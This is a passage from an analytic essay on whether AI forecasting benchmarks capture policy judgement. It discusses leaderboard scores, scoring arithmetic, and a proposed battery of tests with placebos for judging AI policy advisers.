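| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the best forecaster when it did its own research, but Gemini was better when all the models had the same information. So Opus's lead seems to have come from its research. *Tetlock Among the Machines* likewise attributes AI forecasters' success mainly to fast research and historical base rates, and describes their judgement as generally worse than people's.

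Research helps with policy judgement as well as forecasting, because a model can find earlier studies of drinks taxes. But models do well in forecasting tournaments partly by finding news about whether an event is about to happen, and no news report can show what Berkeley's obesity rate would have been without the tax. A model that outperforms others because it finds such news quickly may be no better than them at estimating the tax's effect.

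About 36% of the questions in Bench to the Future 2, or roughly 510, concern policy. Regulatory and policy actions make up 23% of all questions, and US government and public policy makes up 13%. The policy questions appear to be about what governments will do, not what their policies will achieve. For example, one asked whether the lower house of Brazil's Congress would approve a bill on the circular economy by the end of 2025. Opus gave this a 30% chance, and a more accurate system built by the researchers gave it 70%. The house approved the bill.

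Predicting that vote required understanding Brazilian politicians, whereas predicting the law's effect on waste would require understanding Brazilian companies and households. Expert forecasters reviewed 130 of Opus's weakest forecasts and found serious reasoning errors in 24. Most of these errors involved misjudging leaders' incentives or whether leaders would do what they had said. A model that stopped making these errors would be better at predicting whether a city will repeal its drinks tax, but probably no better at predicting whether residents will lose weight.

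ForecastBench has the same limitation. Its dataset questions may cover the interest rate or the number of deaths in a conflict, but they are about the level of an outcome, not how much of it a policy caused. The share of questions about policy effects therefore appears close to zero in both benchmarks. The questions that had resolved by April 2026 were also skewed towards short horizons and data series, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in finding fault with the benchmark.

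### How a good record can mislead

A forecaster can extrapolate trends very well without knowing what would change them. Suppose two forecasters predict obesity rates in 100 cities, and five of the cities have a new drinks tax that cuts obesity by one percentage point. The first forecaster knows what the tax does, and her errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. The second thinks the tax does nothing but is slightly better at extrapolating, with errors of 0.95 points before the tax's effect. Their mean squared errors are

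First: 1² = 1.00

Second: 0.95² + 0.05 × 1² = 0.95

The forecaster who is wrong about the tax gets the better score. If we score only the five taxed cities, the order reverses (1.00 against 1.90), but that is too few to show this reliably.

The review of Opus's errors suggests this happens in practice. One error Liptay and colleagues describe is relying too heavily on past frequencies after something has disrupted the process that produced them, and new policies are often meant to disrupt such processes.

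Forecasts about AI may have had the same weakness. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics) that year, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists this among their repeated underestimates. The post suggests that extrapolating from base rates may work less well for AI than for other subjects, but adds that the misses may be one large correlated error. Experts told its author that an AI forecaster asked to assume rapid AI progress just raises its estimates on every AI question without working out what would follow.

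New evidence doesn't always correct a mistaken view. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues replayed three months of news to AI agents, which could revise their forecasts on 330 questions. In one experiment, all the agents started from the same poor forecasts. GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved as the news arrived, but all three still scored worse than if they had made no prediction. An agent that starts with a mistaken view of a drinks tax might keep most of it after the first sales figures contradict it.

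A bias that appears only on politically contested questions can also barely affect an overall score. Suppose one question in 20 is contested, and on those questions a model's probabilities are 20 percentage points too favourable to government intervention. If its other forecasts are unbiased, this worsens its expected Brier score by 0.05 × 0.2² = 0.002. Bench to the Future 2 can detect differences of about 0.004, so it would probably miss the bias. But policy advice involves many contested questions, and most of the models tested on published economics findings did better when the result favoured intervention.

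Developers can also improve a score without improving the skill it is supposed to measure. ForecastBench entrants could see market prices, and some models copied them. Good Judgment, citing ForecastBench's analysis, reports that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Copying is a sensible way to forecast an election if a good market exists, but there is no market price for what would have happened without a policy.

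Giving a model market prices might raise its score without improving its policy judgement at all, because the correlation of 0.63 came from forecasters who had earned their scores in other ways. If the prices raised the score by 1.5 standard deviations, that correlation would predict an improvement of about 0.95 standard deviations on policy, even if the true improvement were zero. Choosing the top system from a long list causes a similar problem. If 500 systems are equally good and their errors are independent, luck alone will put the top scorer about three standard errors above the average.

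### A battery of different tests

One reply is that a shortcut for one kind of question rarely works on every kind. For example, copying market prices doesn't help an adviser predict the result of an unpublished trial, and remembering published trials doesn't help with a newly generated game. An adviser who does well on several very different tests is therefore more likely to have the skills that policy requires.

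The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose there are *k* tests, each with a correlation of *r* with policy judgement and *ρ* with each other. The correlation between their average and policy judgement is

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*))

If six tests each correlate with policy judgement at *r* = 0.43 and with one another at *ρ* = 0.2, their combined score correlates with policy judgement at 0.74. The chance that the higher scorer of two forecasters is also better on policy then rises from 64% with one test to 77% with all six. If the tests mostly measure the same thing and *ρ* is 0.6, the correlation is only 0.53 and the chance is 68%. More questions of the same kind would reduce the effect of luck on the scores but wouldn't measure the skills the tests miss.

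A battery for an AI adviser might have the following six parts.

| Part | Example | Simple rule to beat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary forecasts, with the same research for every model and no market prices | Will soda sales in a city fall next year? | Continue the recent trend |
| Conditional pairs | What will obesity be in each of 200 cities, with and without a tax? | Give the same answer on both branches |
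| Unpublished randomised trials | How much did a new letter raise payment of fines? | No effect, or the average effect in earlier trials |
| Registered studies of new policies | How much did a phone ban change test scores, using each of two comparison groups? | No effect, or the average effect in earlier studies |
| Long trials with early results | Given the effect after two years, what is the effect after ten? | The early effect lasts, or fades to nothing |
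| Edited games | How many cities will a country gain if it receives 500 gold? | No effect |

The first part measures the skill that existing leaderboards already cover. Because of confounding, a good score on the conditional pairs isn't evidence about effects, but the questions in the other four parts are directly about effects. Organisers would run the first part again with open search to find out how much of a model's accuracy comes from research.

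Each of the four parts about effects would also include placebos. In the trial of payment letters, a placebo might be moving the reference number from the top of the page to the bottom. In the game, it might be a gift of one gold coin. Organisers would mix placebos with real changes and compare how much each moved the model's forecasts. They would also repeat some questions unchanged, to allow for inconsistent answers. Absurd placebos would be easy to spot, so most should sound like something a government might try.

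Organisers should score direction and size separately. For direction, they can count how often the model correctly predicts whether an effect is positive or negative, leaving out studies too imprecise to tell. If 60 independent studies are evenly split between positive and negative effects, a model needs about 63% correct to be two standard errors above guessing. If most of the policies worked, the model's score should be compared with the score from always answering "it works".

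For size, they could use the reduction in squared error compared with predicting no effect. If *e* is the study's estimate and *f* is the forecast, the score is

*e*² − (*f* − *e*)²

averaged over the studies. If a tax truly changes obesity by −1 point, a forecast of −1.5 scores 0.75 on average and a forecast of −3 scores −3. Both have the right direction, but a city would be better off assuming no effect than believing the second. Chance error in the study affects both squared terms equally on average, so it makes the score noisier without favouring either forecast.

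A model could get a high average score by predicting sales very well, even if its forecasts move as much after a placebo as after a real change. Organisers could prevent this by setting a minimum standard for every part and for the placebos before averaging. For contested policies, they could also set a minimum standard for each political side.

Developers could also train their models to pass the battery once they knew its format. Organisers could write new questions for each round, limit the number of entries from each company and add an unannounced kind of test. These measures wouldn't fix a flaw shared by all the parts about real policies. If researchers rarely study the effects of extending a policy to a whole country, for example, a model could pass every part without understanding those effects.

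Running the battery on many models would also give a rough first estimate of *r*, by comparing their scores on ordinary questions with their scores on trials and registered studies. With 30 independent models and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval would run from 0.17 to 0.73. The uncertainty would probably be larger in practice, because models from the same few companies are not really independent. The comparison would also cover only policies whose effects researchers can estimate, and the correlation might be different for other policies.
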